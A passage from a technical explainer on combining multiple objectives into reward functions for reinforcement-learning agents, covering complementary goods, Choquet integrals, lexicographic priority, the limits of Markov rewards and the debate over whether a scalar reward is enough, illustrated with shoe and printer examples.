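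The uniqueness claim needs a stronger condition than linearity. The plain sum is also linear in each value, and so is the printer formula $p+i+8pi$. What singles out the product is proportionality, meaning that doubling one value always doubles the total. For two values, proportionality gives

$$F(x,y)=x\,F(1,y)=xy\,F(1,1).$$

But proportionality also means that a life without kittens has no value, however much pleasure and mathematics it contains. Few people would accept that, so the objection still applies to this list of values.

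The example doesn't show that the three values are complements either, because the additive reward $3\log(\text{pleasure})+2\log(\text{kittens})+\log(\text{maths})$ leads to exactly the same purchases.

### Thresholds and floors

A threshold rule scores a bundle only by whether each good reaches a required amount. It suits goods that someone needs in fixed quantities, with no use for any extra. For example, if the numbers in the bundles were eggs and grams of flour, and a recipe needed 2 eggs and 100 grams of flour, only B would contain enough of both.

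A bundle must earn the reward only when it reaches all the thresholds. A reward that gives one point for each threshold reached is additive and gives the wrong answer in the lottery test. Multiplying the points fixes this, but (2, 99) then scores no better than (0, 0), so the agent gets no credit for coming close.

With a floor, the agent applies the threshold to one objective and maximises another. With a floor of 2 left shoes, the agent picks B, which has the most right shoes of the bundles that qualify. With a floor of 3 it picks A, and with no floor it picks C. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly uses constrained optimisation to train language models with a primary objective and a safety objective.

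A floor expresses a limited kind of complementarity, in which right shoes count only once there are enough left shoes. Left shoes above the floor count for nothing. With a floor of 2 left shoes, the agent prefers 2 left and 100 right shoes to 50 left and 99 right, giving up 48 pairs for one more right shoe. A floor therefore suits an objective that needs to reach a certain level and has no value beyond it.

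It also matters whether the floor applies to every outcome or only to the average. An equal chance of (4, 0) or (0, 200) averages 2 left shoes and 100 right shoes, the same as B, but never makes a pair. Existing methods differ on this. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) describes one that limits the expected value of a penalty and another that limits how bad the penalty gets in the worst cases.

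### Lexicographic priority

Under *lexicographic priority*, the agent compares options on the most important objective first and uses the next only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by first letter, then by second. Skalse and colleagues give the example of Isaac Asimov's three Laws of Robotics, some of which are categorically more important than others.

Priority ranks objectives by importance but doesn't express how they depend on each other. An agent that gives priority to left shoes prefers (4, 0) to (3, 3), although (4, 0) contains no pairs and (3, 3) contains three. Its ranking of either kind of shoe never depends on the number of the other kind, so its preferences pass the reversal test.

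The weighted sum $201x+y$ can reproduce this ranking for whole shoes and at most 200 of each kind. It always puts the bundle with more left shoes first, because one left shoe outweighs any difference in right shoes. If amounts vary continuously, no such weight exists, because any difference in left shoes, however small, would have to outweigh the largest difference in right shoes. The ranking then violates the Archimedean condition, and no real-valued function can represent it.

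A large weight also fails to give left shoes strict priority under risk. With a weight of 201, a 1% chance of losing a left shoe lowers the expected score by 2.01 points, so the agent would accept that risk in return for three more right shoes. An agent that gives strict priority to the expected number of left shoes would refuse.

Skalse and colleagues therefore keep the objectives separate. Their agent estimates each action's future reward on each objective. It discards every action whose estimate on the most important objective is below the best by more than a small tolerance, then repeats this for the next objective with the remaining actions.

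The agent's choice depends on the size of the tolerance. Suppose it chooses among A, B and C and gives priority to left shoes. With a tolerance of 0, it keeps only A. With a tolerance of 1, it keeps A and B, then picks B for its right shoes. With a tolerance of 3, it keeps all three and picks C. The proof that the agent learns the correct priorities requires a tolerance smaller than every difference between two actions' true values, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a designer generally can't know this limit beforehand. For larger tolerances, they prove a weaker guarantee, that the eventual loss on each of the two most important objectives is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, where $\tau$ is the tolerance and $\gamma$ is the factor that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. With $\tau=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, this bound is 1.

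Another of their algorithms uses a weighted sum at each update but keeps changing the weights. If improving a less important objective starts to harm a more important one, the algorithm raises the weight on the more important one. The designer ranks the objectives by importance but doesn't choose the weights.

#### Priority compared with a floor

Skalse and colleagues stress that priority differs from maximising one reward subject to a constraint on another. With a constraint, the designer has to choose a minimum. If the minimum is 3 left shoes and only 2 are available, no option qualifies. If 10 are available, the agent has no reason to get more than 3. When left shoes have priority, the agent gets as many of them as it can, no matter how many right shoes it gives up, and the designer doesn't need to set a minimum.

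*SPA* (2025) applies the idea to language models, putting harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. Its formula maximises helpfulness while keeping harmlessness at a target. Setting the target at the best achievable level gives harmlessness strict priority, while setting it at an acceptable level gives a floor.

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes two ways to relax strict priority. An absolute threshold might require a traveller to arrive within 30 minutes, while a slack might allow a trip up to 20% slower than the fastest possible. Only the slack adjusts when traffic makes a half-hour trip impossible. The thresholded method that Smith and colleagues compared with SFELLA uses an absolute threshold. With a threshold of 2 left shoes, it ranks bundle B first, then A, then C, because A and B both reach the threshold and B has more right shoes.

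### The Choquet integral

The minimum gives spare shoes no value, and the sum gives them full value. The *Choquet integral* covers both cases and the cases between them by giving a weight $\mu(S)$ to each set $S$ of objectives instead of to each objective. The empty set has weight 0, the full set has weight 1, and adding an objective to a set never lowers its weight.

To score a bundle, sort its scores from lowest to highest, $x_{(1)}\le\dots\le x_{(n)}$, and let $x_{(0)}=0$. Then

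$$C(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(x_{(i)}-x_{(i-1)}\bigr)\,\mu(\{(i),\dots,(n)\}).$$

The formula adds up the scores in layers. It counts the lowest layer, which every objective's score reaches, in full. It multiplies each higher layer by the weight of the set of objectives whose scores reach it.

With two goods that each have weight $a$ alone, this becomes

$$\min(x,y)+a\,[\max(x,y)-\min(x,y)].$$

Each matched pair of shoes counts as 1, and each spare shoe counts as $a$. The interaction term for one unit of each good is $1-2a$, so the goods are complements if $a$ is below one half and substitutes if it is above. The rule is the minimum at $a=0$, the average at $a=1/2$, and the maximum at $a=1$.

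A scores 3, B scores $2+98a$, and C scores $200a$. A beats B when $3>2+98a$, which means that $a$ is below $1/98$. The complete order changes as follows:

| Value of a spare shoe, $a$ | Order, best first |
|---|---|
| Below 1/98 (about 0.0102) | A, B, C |
| From 1/98 to 0.015 | B, A, C |
| From 0.015 to 1/51 (about 0.0196) | B, C, A |
| Above 1/51 | C, B, A |

So bundles of strong complements can still rank in the same order as under the plain sum, as with the shoes that have a resale value. Their owner rightly prefers C, because selling 200 right shoes brings in more than A is worth. These preferences failed the cancellation test, so no sum fits them for all bundles. The two-good Choquet form with $a=1/12$ fits them exactly, because it equals $\min(x,y)+0.1(x+y)$ divided by 1.2.

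#### Three or more objectives

The set weights can make some pairs complements and others substitutes. For example, the following weights reproduce the reversal in the school example from Grabisch and Labreuche:

| Set | Weight |
|---|---|
| Mathematics alone; physics alone | 0.45 |
| Language alone | 0.30 |
| Mathematics and physics | 0.50 |
| Language and either science | 0.90 |
| All three | 1 |

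With marks in the order mathematics, physics, language, the student with (40, 90, 60) scores

$$40+20\times0.9+30\times0.45=71.5,$$

and the one with (40, 60, 90) scores 67. Among the students with 80 in mathematics, (80, 90, 60) scores 74.5 and (80, 60, 90) scores 81, so the preference reverses. The two sciences are substitutes because together they have a weight of only 0.5, although each has 0.45 alone. Each science is a complement to language. Grabisch and colleagues measure a pair's overall interaction by averaging its interaction terms over the sets of other objectives that may be present. The average is −0.45 for the two sciences and 0.10 for language with either science.

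If every set without the phone has weight 0, the total can't exceed the phone's score, however good the headphones are. Timonin calls such an objective a *veto*. If all the weights are 0 or 1, the integral reduces to a combination of minimums and maximums. For example, a camera that needs a lens and either a battery or a mains cable has the value $\min(\text{lens},\max(\text{battery},\text{cable}))$.

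The number of weights grows as quickly as the full set of combination terms, so designers often allow only pairwise interactions. *Robust sustainable development assessment with composite indices aggregating interacting dimensions* (2018) describes this as enough in most real applications.

#### Comparison with product terms

The Choquet integral, written in terms of interactions, is a sum over groups of scores, in which each group's coefficient multiplies the smallest score in the group. The multilinear form uses the same coefficients but multiplies each by the product of the group's scores. The two agree when every score is 0 or 1, so both reproduce the printer table once its values are divided by 10. They can differ at scores in between, so if the printer and the ink each score 0.5, the Choquet integral gives 0.5 and the multilinear form gives 0.3.

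Grabisch and colleagues show that the multilinear form can go badly wrong outside the range from 0 to 1. Take two substitutes, each with weight 0.9 alone. Two scores of 1 give a total of 1, but two scores of 3 give

$$0.9\times3+0.9\times3-0.8\times9=-1.8.$$

The total falls although both objectives improved. The Choquet integral gives 3. It never falls when a score rises, and multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change how it ranks the options. But like the minimum, it requires the scores to be on a common scale.

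With $a=0.1$, a loss on one objective counts for more than an equal gain. A bundle that scores 1 on one objective and 0 on the other is worth 0.1, but a bundle that scores −1 and 0 is worth −0.9. This is reasonable if a defect in one part spoils the whole. If gains and losses should count equally, Grabisch and colleagues recommend a variant called the Šipoš integral, which treats positive and negative scores separately and values the second bundle at −0.1.

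### Pareto dominance

A designer who doesn't know enough to choose any of these rules can still check whether one bundle *Pareto-dominates* another, meaning that it has at least as much of every good and more of at least one. This test assumes only that more is better, so it often leaves bundles unranked. A has the most left shoes, C has the most right shoes, and B is in the middle on both counts, so none of the three dominates another. A fourth bundle of (3, 100) would rank above A and B because it dominates them, but it would not dominate C.

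*Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) likewise argues that a designer who knows only that utility rises with each objective can rank some of an agent's policies but not all of them. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe agents that learn a set of policies suited to different trade-offs and leave the choice among them until later. This avoids committing to a rule too early, but most existing algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, and most research considers two to four.

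Checking for Pareto dominance can also reveal where the other rules tie two outcomes even though one is better. The minimum scores (3, 3) and (3, 100) equally, so an agent that maximizes it has no reason to accept 97 free right shoes. If the extra shoes have even a small resale value, the Choquet form with a small positive $a$ is a better choice.

### Choosing a rule from the tests

When the tests rule out an additive reward, these questions help to choose another rule:

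1. Does the better level of one objective depend on another, as with wine and fish? If so, none of these rules works on the original scores, because they all assume that a higher score is never worse. The designer needs a generalised additive model with a term for the pair.
2. When losing some of one good makes a bundle worse, can more of the others ever make up for it? If not, and spare goods are worthless, the minimum fits.
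3. Does one objective outweigh any amount of another, even when the other is absent? Someone who prefers (4, 0) to (3, 3) for this reason has a priority, not a need for pairs. A floor is better if the important objective only has to reach a known level.
4. Does every good stop adding value at a fixed amount, with nothing gained unless all of them reach it? A threshold rule is enough.
5. Does doubling one good always make up for halving the other? The product then ranks sure bundles correctly, but so does a sum of logarithms if all amounts are positive. For risky choices, the product also requires the person to be indifferent between a gamble on one good and its average amount for certain.
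6. Do spare goods keep a steady value, or does the trade-off between two objectives depend on a third? The Choquet integral can represent both if the scores share a scale. If they don't, Grabisch and Labreuche point out that a generalised additive model doesn't need one.

If more than one rule still fits, the designer should ask about a bundle to which the rules assign different values. For example, asking whether a spare right shoe is worth anything is enough to distinguish the minimum from the Choquet form.

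## Complementary goods gathered over time and under chance

The bundles so far have arrived all at once, but a reinforcement-learning agent collects goods over many steps. At each step, the agent observes a *state*, takes an action and receives a reward. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The *return* is the total reward collected over one *run*, or attempt at the task. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 per step.

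The return is a second sum, over time steps instead of objectives. Standard reinforcement learning also uses a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state and action. This is awkward for complementary goods, because a right shoe completes a pair only if the agent has already picked up a left shoe. A Markov reward for picking up the right shoe must be the same either way, unless the state shows which shoes the agent holds.

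### Three places to apply the rule

Let $r_t$ be the list of shoes collected at step $t$, and let the rule $u$ be the minimum of left and right. A designer can apply $u$ at three points:

- **Each step:** score each step's shoes, add the scores and average over runs, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t u(r_t)\right]$.
- **Each run:** add up a run's shoes, score the total and average over runs, $\mathbb{E}\left[u\left(\sum_t r_t\right)\right]$.
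- **Average returns:** average each kind of shoe over runs, then score the averages, $u\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]\right)$.

If $u$ is a weighted sum, the three scores are equal, because the order of adding and averaging doesn't matter. For the minimum it does. Consider three policies:

- P picks up one shoe per run, a left shoe in half the runs and a right shoe in the other half.
- Q opens a box that holds a pair half the time and nothing otherwise.
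- R picks up a left shoe, then a right shoe at the next step.

| Policy | Scoring each step | Scoring each run | Scoring average returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Scoring each run is the only method that gives the average number of pairs. Scoring each step misses R's pair because the two shoes arrive at different times. Scoring average returns gives P a score of half a pair per run, although P never makes a pair. No rule for scoring average returns can distinguish P from Q, because their averages are identical. P and Q are the two lotteries from the lottery test, with shoes in place of the printer and ink.

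Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) explain in *It's a matter of timescale* when each choice is appropriate. Scoring each step suits a car that may hit things, because injury rises steeply with the force of an impact and many light bumps do less harm than one heavy crash. Scoring each run suits a patient who will have a treatment only once. Scoring average returns suits a company that processes thousands of videos a day and cares about its average power use and delay.

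With complementary goods, it matters whether the owner can combine goods from different runs. If all the shoes go into one store, P's left shoes can eventually be paired with its right shoes. Over 100 runs, P makes about 46 pairs on average and Q makes 50, so treating them as equal is a fair approximation. But over two runs, P averages half a pair and Q averages one.

Scoring average returns can also make a random policy the best one. In a two-step example from *AETDICE*, the score is the product of two objectives. Either of two specialised actions scores 9, and a balanced action scores 16. Choosing at random between the specialised actions gives average returns whose product is 25, so this policy is best when average returns are scored, even though each run still scores 9.

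### What a Markov reward can rank

Suppose an agent picks up one shoe and chooses left with probability $p$. If the designer scores the policy by the smaller of its average returns for left and right shoes, the score is $\min(p,1-p)$, which is highest at $p=1/2$. Under any Markov reward that gives $a$ for a left shoe and $b$ for a right shoe, the agent's average reward is $pa+(1-p)b$. This is linear in $p$, so no choice of $a$ and $b$ gives the even mixture a higher average reward than both pure policies.

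Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that this happens in general. Take any rule that ranks policies by their average returns on several objectives. If some Markov reward ranks all the policies in the same order, then a weighted sum of the objectives' rewards does too. The argument runs as follows:

1. For each policy, list how often it takes each action in each state, on average, with later visits discounted. The policy's average return is the reward for each state and action times its entry in this list, added up. It is therefore a linear function of the list, whatever the Markov reward.
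2. The rule uses only the objectives' average returns, so it ranks two policies level if they have the same average return on every objective. A Markov reward that reproduces the ranking must also give these two policies the same average return.
3. The lists of all possible policies fill a solid region, so the same must hold for small changes in every direction within it. Any change that leaves all the objectives' returns the same also leaves the new reward's return the same.
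4. A linear function with this property is a weighted sum of the objectives' returns, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

No Markov reward can therefore reproduce the minimum of the average returns, unless the same objective is the lowest under every policy, as with the person who always has more right shoes than left. Skalse and Abate show that Markov rewards also cannot reproduce priorities, floors or counts of thresholds reached, except in trivial cases. A large weight could imitate priority when shoes are counted in whole numbers, but policies can randomise, so their average numbers of shoes vary continuously and no weight is large enough.

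The theorem also excludes some rules in which the objectives don't interact. For example, $\log J_1+\log J_2$, where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are average returns, has a separate term for each objective but isn't a weighted sum of $J_1$ and $J_2$. A designer who wants diminishing returns on a whole run's total therefore has the same difficulty as one who wants pairs.

Skalse and Abate prove a related result for the return of a single run. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable runs identically and the discount factor is at least one half, their returns differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. So, for example, no Markov reward can give the logarithm of another reward's return. The proof builds runs from two kinds of step. When the discount factor is at least one half, some sequence of these steps produces any given return between those from repeating either step forever, much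 as binary digits can represent any fraction.

#### Limits of the theorem

The theorem concerns the ranking of all policies. A designer who only needs one known policy to rank highest can assign a reward of 0 to the action it would take and −1 to any other. Skalse and Abate note that this works for every deterministic policy. They still prefer to require the whole ranking, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must be able to compare the policies it does find. Writing a reward this way also requires knowing the right behaviour in advance.

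Even this weaker aim can fail. No Markov reward makes it uniquely best to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, because playing rock every time would score just as well. A Markov reward also cannot express "always go in the same direction", because if always going left and always going right are both optimal, so is switching between them.

The theorem also holds the states, their dynamics and the discount factor fixed. If the designer can change what the state contains, a Markov reward can score each run by any rule.

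### Paying for each change in value

The solution is to record what the agent has collected so far. Let $z_t$ be the bundle collected before step $t$, starting with the empty bundle $z_0$, and make it part of the state. At each step, pay the agent the change in the bundle's value:

$$\tilde r_t=u(z_t+r_t)-u(z_t)=u(z_{t+1})-u(z_t).$$

Over a run of $T$ steps, the payments add up to

$$[u(z_1)-u(z_0)]+[u(z_2)-u(z_1)]+\dots+[u(z_T)-u(z_{T-1})]=u(z_T)-u(z_0).$$

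Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last values remain. If the empty bundle is worth 0, the undiscounted return equals the value of the final bundle.

Under policy R, the left shoe gives a reward of 0 and the right shoe gives 1. With the printer table, whichever item comes first gives 1 and the other gives 9. These rewards depend only on the current enlarged state and action, so the reward function is Markov and ordinary algorithms can maximise it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the states have changed.

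What the agent has to remember depends on how the objectives are combined. With a weighted sum, a left shoe always adds the same reward, so the agent doesn't need a record of what it has collected. With a separate curve for each objective, the reward for a left shoe depends on how many left shoes the agent already has. If left and right shoes are treated as complements, the reward also depends on how many right shoes it has, so the agent has to keep track of both.

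A designer could instead give the agent the whole reward $u(z_T)$ at the end of the run, as some earlier methods do. *AETDICE* spreads the reward over the steps so that the agent gets more frequent feedback. But with perfect complements, the agent still gets no reward for the first shoe.

#### A larger state

If an agent can collect up to 200 shoes of each kind, there are 201 × 201 = 40,401 possible records, and the agent may need to learn a different action for each record in each original state. With continuous amounts, the number of possible records is infinite, even if the original task had only a few states.

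A suitable rule can reduce this number. Under the minimum, a left shoe gives a reward of 1 if the agent has more right shoes than left, and 0 otherwise. The agent therefore needs to remember only the difference between the two counts, which has 401 possible values.

Some tasks need no extra memory because the agent has the same total reward whenever it reaches a given state. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) mentions fully deterministic environments and tasks that give rewards only on the final step.

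#### Discounting

The payments add up exactly only if the algorithm doesn't discount them, and *AETDICE* accordingly uses runs of fixed length with no discounting. With a discount factor $\gamma$, and the empty bundle worth 0, the return becomes

$$\gamma^{T-1}u(z_T)+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}u(z_t).$$

The agent now gets credit for having a valuable bundle early as well as for ending with one. If $\gamma=0.9$, policy Q's 50% chance of a pair at the first step is worth 0.5, while a certain pair completed at the eighth step is worth $0.9^7$, or about 0.48, so the agent would prefer the gamble. This is reasonable if the owner is impatient, but not if only the final bundle matters.

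Multiplying each reward by $\gamma^{-t}$ cancels the discount, but the state then has to include the time. The rewards can also become very large. With $\gamma=0.99$, the factor after 1,000 steps is about 23,000.

Discounting the shoes before applying the rule causes a different problem. With $\gamma=0.9$, a left shoe collected now counts as 1 and a right shoe collected ten steps later counts as 0.35, so the agent gets credit for about a third of a pair.

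#### Rewards after deployment

An agent trained on an ordinary Markov reward no longer needs the reward once it has stopped learning. Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent whose policy depends on the rewards collected so far must keep receiving rewards to determine its state. They say that earlier work had overlooked this requirement.

Their example can be restated with shoes. The agent receives either four left shoes or four right shoes, with equal probability, and can then choose four more of either kind. If it knows what it received, it makes four pairs in every run. If it doesn't, it chooses wrongly half the time and makes two pairs on average.

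This problem arises when measuring the reward takes equipment that the agent doesn't otherwise use, so an agent that can see its own shoes doesn't have it. Vamplew and Foale cite robots that learned to fold clothes, open doors and handle fluids from rewards measured with thermal cameras, motion capture and accelerometers. This equipment may be too expensive to keep after training, and it may fail if kept. A simulator may also compute rewards from internal variables that nobody can measure on a real robot.

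One proposal is to train a reward model to predict the rewards from what the agent can observe. This is easier than learning a reward from human judgements, because the designer can use the true rewards from training as examples. But the model can only predict the average result of a random step. In the shoe example, it would predict two left and two right shoes every time, which never happens.

For this reason, an agent that will have to rely on the reward model later should train with it from the start. Suppose the agent could also choose a safe option that always gives three of each kind. An agent trained with the true rewards takes the gamble because it expects to make four pairs, but after deployment it averages only two. An agent trained with the reward model learns to take the safe option. Vamplew and Foale support their case with worked examples like these and report no experiments.

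### Two sets of experiments from 2026

*AETDICE* enlarges the state and uses the changes in value as rewards, then optimises how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. The method can also constrain average returns, since they are linear in these frequencies. Because the agent can't try new actions during training, a penalty keeps the frequencies close to those in the recorded data. The final policy copies the recorded actions, with more weight on those that the optimised frequencies favour.

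In one test, a taxi serves two groups of passengers. When the designer scores each episode, the trained taxi serves both groups in every episode. When the designer scores average returns instead, it serves only one group per episode and balances the groups across episodes, much like policy P. In one recorded situation, the taxi had already served the first group three times. The policy trained on scores for each episode switched to the second group, while the policy trained on averages stayed with the first. A policy trained with a setting between the two chose at random.

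This shows that the memory changes behaviour as intended, but it doesn't test complementary goods, because the taxi's value for each run is a sum of logarithms, one for each group. Such a sum produces balance without making the groups complements.

In the test with an exponential curve for each objective, a simulated four-legged robot moves in two perpendicular directions. The table gives average scores when the designer adds the two curves.

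| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Existing offline algorithm with the enlarged state | 1251 |
| *AETDICE*, set up for this objective | 1067 |
| Weighted sum, second direction only | 1221 |
| Weighted sum, first direction only | 725 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 685 |

The enlarged state does only about 2% better than the best weighted sum, although a designer using a weighted sum would have to know which direction to favour. When the designer instead adds the logarithms of the two average scores, the robot goes in one direction in 67% of runs and in the other in 33%.

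Only the efficiency tests include a real interaction. Each run's score is $d^{\rho}/e^{1-\rho}$, where $d$ is distance, $e$ is energy use and $\rho$ sets their relative importance. Extra distance is worth more when energy use is low, so distance and saved energy are complements. The collapses that made the safety term necessary were frequent at $\rho=0.1$, where saving energy mattered far more than moving.

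#### Limits on toxic exposure

Mertens and colleagues argue that a designer may need to apply rules at all three points in the same problem. In their example, an employer assigns three workers to three tasks each day for 30 days. A worker's daily dose of a toxin is the task's toxicity × (1 − the worker's skill), plus noise. The tasks have toxicities of 70, 25 and 10, and the workers have skills of 0.75, 0.60 and 0.20. S-shaped curves score a worker's dose as safe or unsafe, with thresholds of 25 a day and 400 a month, and the employer's utility is the sum of the three workers' scores. The researchers trained each method with three random seeds.

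| Scoring | What the trained policy did |
|---|---|
| Each day | Kept workers on tasks that matched their skill |
| Each month | Rotated workers, with monthly doses near 400 but some days over the daily limit |
| Average over months | Rotated the two more skilled workers and let the third exceed the limit |
| Product of all three | Gave the third worker the most toxic task even more often |

Daily scoring does not account for how doses build up. By the paper's formula, the most skilled worker receives a dose of 17.5 a day on the most toxic task, which is below the daily threshold but adds up to about 525 over the month.

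The contrast between the monthly and average policies is less convincing. A worker exactly at the monthly threshold scores one half, so three workers at the threshold score 1.5 in total. Permanently assigning the least skilled worker to the most toxic task keeps the other two well below the threshold and scores nearly 2, both in a typical month and on average. The rotation is therefore not the best policy for monthly scoring either, and the difference between the policies may come from the training algorithms, since the researchers used a different one for each row.

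Multiplying the three scores treats safety over a day, a month and the long run as complements. Mertens and colleagues take the result to mean that the employer needs more workers or better protection. But each score still adds up the workers' safety, so two safe workers can make up for one who isn't. An employer who wants everyone to be safe should also take the minimum over workers.

For rules applied only to average returns, Skalse and Abate outline a simpler approach. If the rule is smooth, an algorithm can adjust the policy in whichever direction raises the score fastest. The minimum has a corner, so they propose a softened version:

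$$\frac{\sum_i J_i e^{-\alpha J_i}}{\sum_i e^{-\alpha J_i}}.$$

A larger $\alpha$ brings the softmin-weighted average $\frac{\sum_i J_i e^{-\alpha J_i}}{\sum_i e^{-\alpha J_i}}$ closer to the minimum, but this average can fall when an objective improves. With $\alpha=1$ and no left shoes, one right shoe scores 0.27 but five score only 0.03, so the agent would have a reason to throw shoes away. The formula $-\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\sum_i e^{-\alpha J_i}$ also approaches the minimum as $\alpha$ grows, and it always rises when one objective improves and the others stay the same.

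### Whether one number is enough

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* (2021) that maximising a scalar reward, a single number at each step, could account for intelligence and all its abilities. They wrote that "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as attitudes to risk. They regarded methods for several objectives as specialised solutions that usually don't generalise.

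In reply, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) argue in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted combinations are the problem, because some good compromises never score highest under any weights. Suppose an agent can choose 10 left shoes, 10 right shoes or 4 of each. With nonnegative weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the best single-kind option scores at least $5(w_1+w_2)$ and the mixed option scores $4(w_1+w_2)$. Unless both weights are zero, the agent never picks the mixed option, which is the only one that makes any pairs.

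They also argue that an agent with separate rewards can adapt more easily. If it has learned how its actions affect each kind of shoe, it can change its behaviour when the owner starts to want spare left shoes. An agent that has learned only from a reward for pairs has to start learning again. Finally, they reverse the point about generality, arguing that methods for lists of rewards are more general because a single reward is a list with one entry.

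A defender of scalar reward can answer that listing the objectives separately makes no difference once the designer has chosen a rule for combining them. Each run then has one value, and the agent maximises the average of that value. For example, the minimum of the numbers of left and right shoes is a single objective, the number of pairs.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) support this answer in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, where they prove that non-linear rules applied to several returns in each run can express exactly the same rankings of policies as non-linear rules applied to one return. This works because the single reward can be chosen so that every possible run has a different return, which identifies the run. For example, suppose each left shoe earns a reward of 1 and each right shoe earns 1,000. If there are always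 fewer than 1,000 left shoes, a return of 3,002 means 3 right shoes and 2 left shoes, so a rule can recover both counts and assign a value of 2, one for each pair.

This return is formally a single number, but it still encodes both counts. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that the proof has to allow completely arbitrary rules, including ones that aren't continuous or increasing, and that this may limit its practical importance.

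The equivalence also fails for average returns. A designer may want a pair in at least half of all runs and not care about increasing that share further. Assigning values to individual runs can't express this preference. If a run with a pair is worth more than one without, raising the chance of a pair from 50% to 60% must increase the average return, and so count as an improvement.

Silver and co-authors are right that a single number can describe any preferences over runs that meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, however strongly the goods interact. But that number needn't be a weighted combination of the objectives, and a Markov reward may not be able to produce it without a larger state. Their claim about risk has a similar limitation, since Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward generally can't represent risk-averse preferences over another reward's return.

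Vamplew and colleagues are right about weighted sums and the practical value of keeping the objectives separate, but their claim about biology is too strong. A single reward signal can combine pain and hunger if it depends on the animal's state, penalising pain at once and hunger only when it becomes severe. They conclude that no single signal could combine the two because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days.

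### Comparing 17 ways to specify an objective

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 methods of specifying what an agent should do. One method is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determine whether each method is at least as expressive as each of the others. Five of the methods can each express a ranking that none of the other four can. The table gives an example of each of these five, using shoes or the printer and ink.

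| Method | How it scores a policy | Use for complementary goods |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Adds discounted rewards that can depend on a finite internal memory | Can pay for a right shoe only if the memory records a spare left one |
| Linear temporal logic | Gives the probability that a logical statement about the run is true | Can ask for a left shoe and a right shoe eventually, but can't give nothing, a printer and the pair three different values |
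| Limit average reward | Averages the reward per step over an endless run | Can reward a steady supply of pairs, but ignores a single pair found early |
| Non-linear rule on one average return | Applies a curve or threshold after averaging over runs | Can require a certain average number of pairs if the state already shows when a pair is complete |
| Regularised reward | Adds a term that depends on the policy's action probabilities | Can encourage or discourage random choices, but doesn't record earlier shoes |

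The reward machine is the most direct of these for complementary goods. It is a compact form of the enlarged state in which the designer chooses what the agent remembers, such as the difference between the numbers of left and right shoes.

With enough objectives, rules on average returns can express every ranking that rules on individual runs can. But this may require a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which is 40,000 rewards for 100 states and 4 actions. With only two rewards, one counting left shoes and the other right shoes, rules on average returns still rank policies P and Q equally.

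These results cover only policies whose action probabilities depend on the current state alone. They also don't show which methods are practical, and Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can efficiently optimise the most expressive ones in general.

### Objectives with different discount rates

Even a plain weighted sum can need memory if its objectives have different discount rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work is worth 0.3. The daily discount factor is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, so future play loses value much faster. A plan's value is the sum of its discounted play and discounted work.

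| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the person plans afresh each day, they face the same choice with the same values tomorrow, so they play again. They never work, and they end up with the plan worth 1.00. The two objectives don't interact, so the failure comes only from how they combine over time.

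Pitis proves that the problem is general. Suppose the combined preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and treat two options as equally good whenever they are equally good under every objective. By Harsanyi's theorem, the combined value is then a weighted sum of the objectives' values. Suppose also that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match tomorrow's preferences. If every objective has a non-zero weight and the method has to work for any set of objectives, no Markov reward can combine objectives with different discount factors.

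To see why, suppose two policies do equally well on the first objective but not on the second. Only the second objective affects this comparison, so the combined preferences have to discount the future at its rate. Swapping the objectives shows that the combined preferences must also use the first objective's rate, which is possible only if the two rates are equal. Skalse and Abate report that a 2022 workshop paper by Pitis, Bailey and Ba had already shown that the best policy for such a sum may have to change over time.

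The solution is again to enlarge the state, and Pitis's method adds one parameter for each objective. In the example, the person only needs to remember each objective's current weight and multiply it by that objective's discount factor every day. Today, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so the person plays. Tomorrow, play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so they work. Play's weight keeps shrinking faster than work's, so they keep working, which is the plan worth 3.20.

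## Learning complementarity from human judgements

Every rule for combining objectives needs numbers, such as the 8 points that a printer and ink are worth together beyond their separate values. A designer usually has to infer these numbers from people's answers, but many ordinary questions can't reveal them.

### Questions that can reveal an interaction

Rating goods one at a time doesn't show how much they are worth together. If someone rates a printer at 1 and its ink at 1, the pair could still be worth 2, 10 or only 1 to them.

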